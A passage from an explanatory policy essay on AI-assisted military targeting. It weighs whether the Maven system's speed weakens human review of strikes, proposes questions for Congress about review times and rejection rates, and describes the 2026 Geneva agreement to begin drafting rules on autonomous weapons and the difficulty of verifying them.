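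Wittman and the witnesses could both be right, because Wittman is talking about whether a person approves strikes and the witnesses are talking about whether that approval accomplishes anything. CSIS's claim is plausible where Maven saves an officer from switching between programs, but CSIS gives no error rates from before and after Maven's adoption. The closest to direct evidence against the claim is CNN's report that officials bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. The report describes people skipping a check to save time, but it doesn't establish that AI's speed made them do it, and it concerns a building that had stood in the same place for years.

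Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want lawmakers to question the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting and its protections against civilian harm. Data on target reviews would test the four-premise argument better than another assurance. Congress could ask how many people reviewed targets in the Iran campaign, how long each review took for launchers and for buildings, and how often reviewers rejected targets before and after Maven was introduced. If review times fell only for launchers and rejection rates held steady, the pressure would be real but limited to cases where speed matters. If reviewers rejected fixed buildings less often, even though the target lists were no better than before, that would suggest they had stopped checking targets they had time to check.

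Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

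Common rules are the obvious answer to the duel between two rocket batteries, in which each side trims its checks because the other might, but they would be hard to verify. Inspectors who can count missiles can't see how long an enemy's officers study a file, and an army can change a weapon's software after the inspectors leave. Two years is also long compared with the Pentagon's goal of fielding each new model within 30 days, so a text that names particular technologies would soon be out of date. It could last longer if it instead specified which judgments people must make, and when. Even then, rules on weapons that attack without human approval may not cover a system like Maven, where a person always gives the final approval, however quickly.
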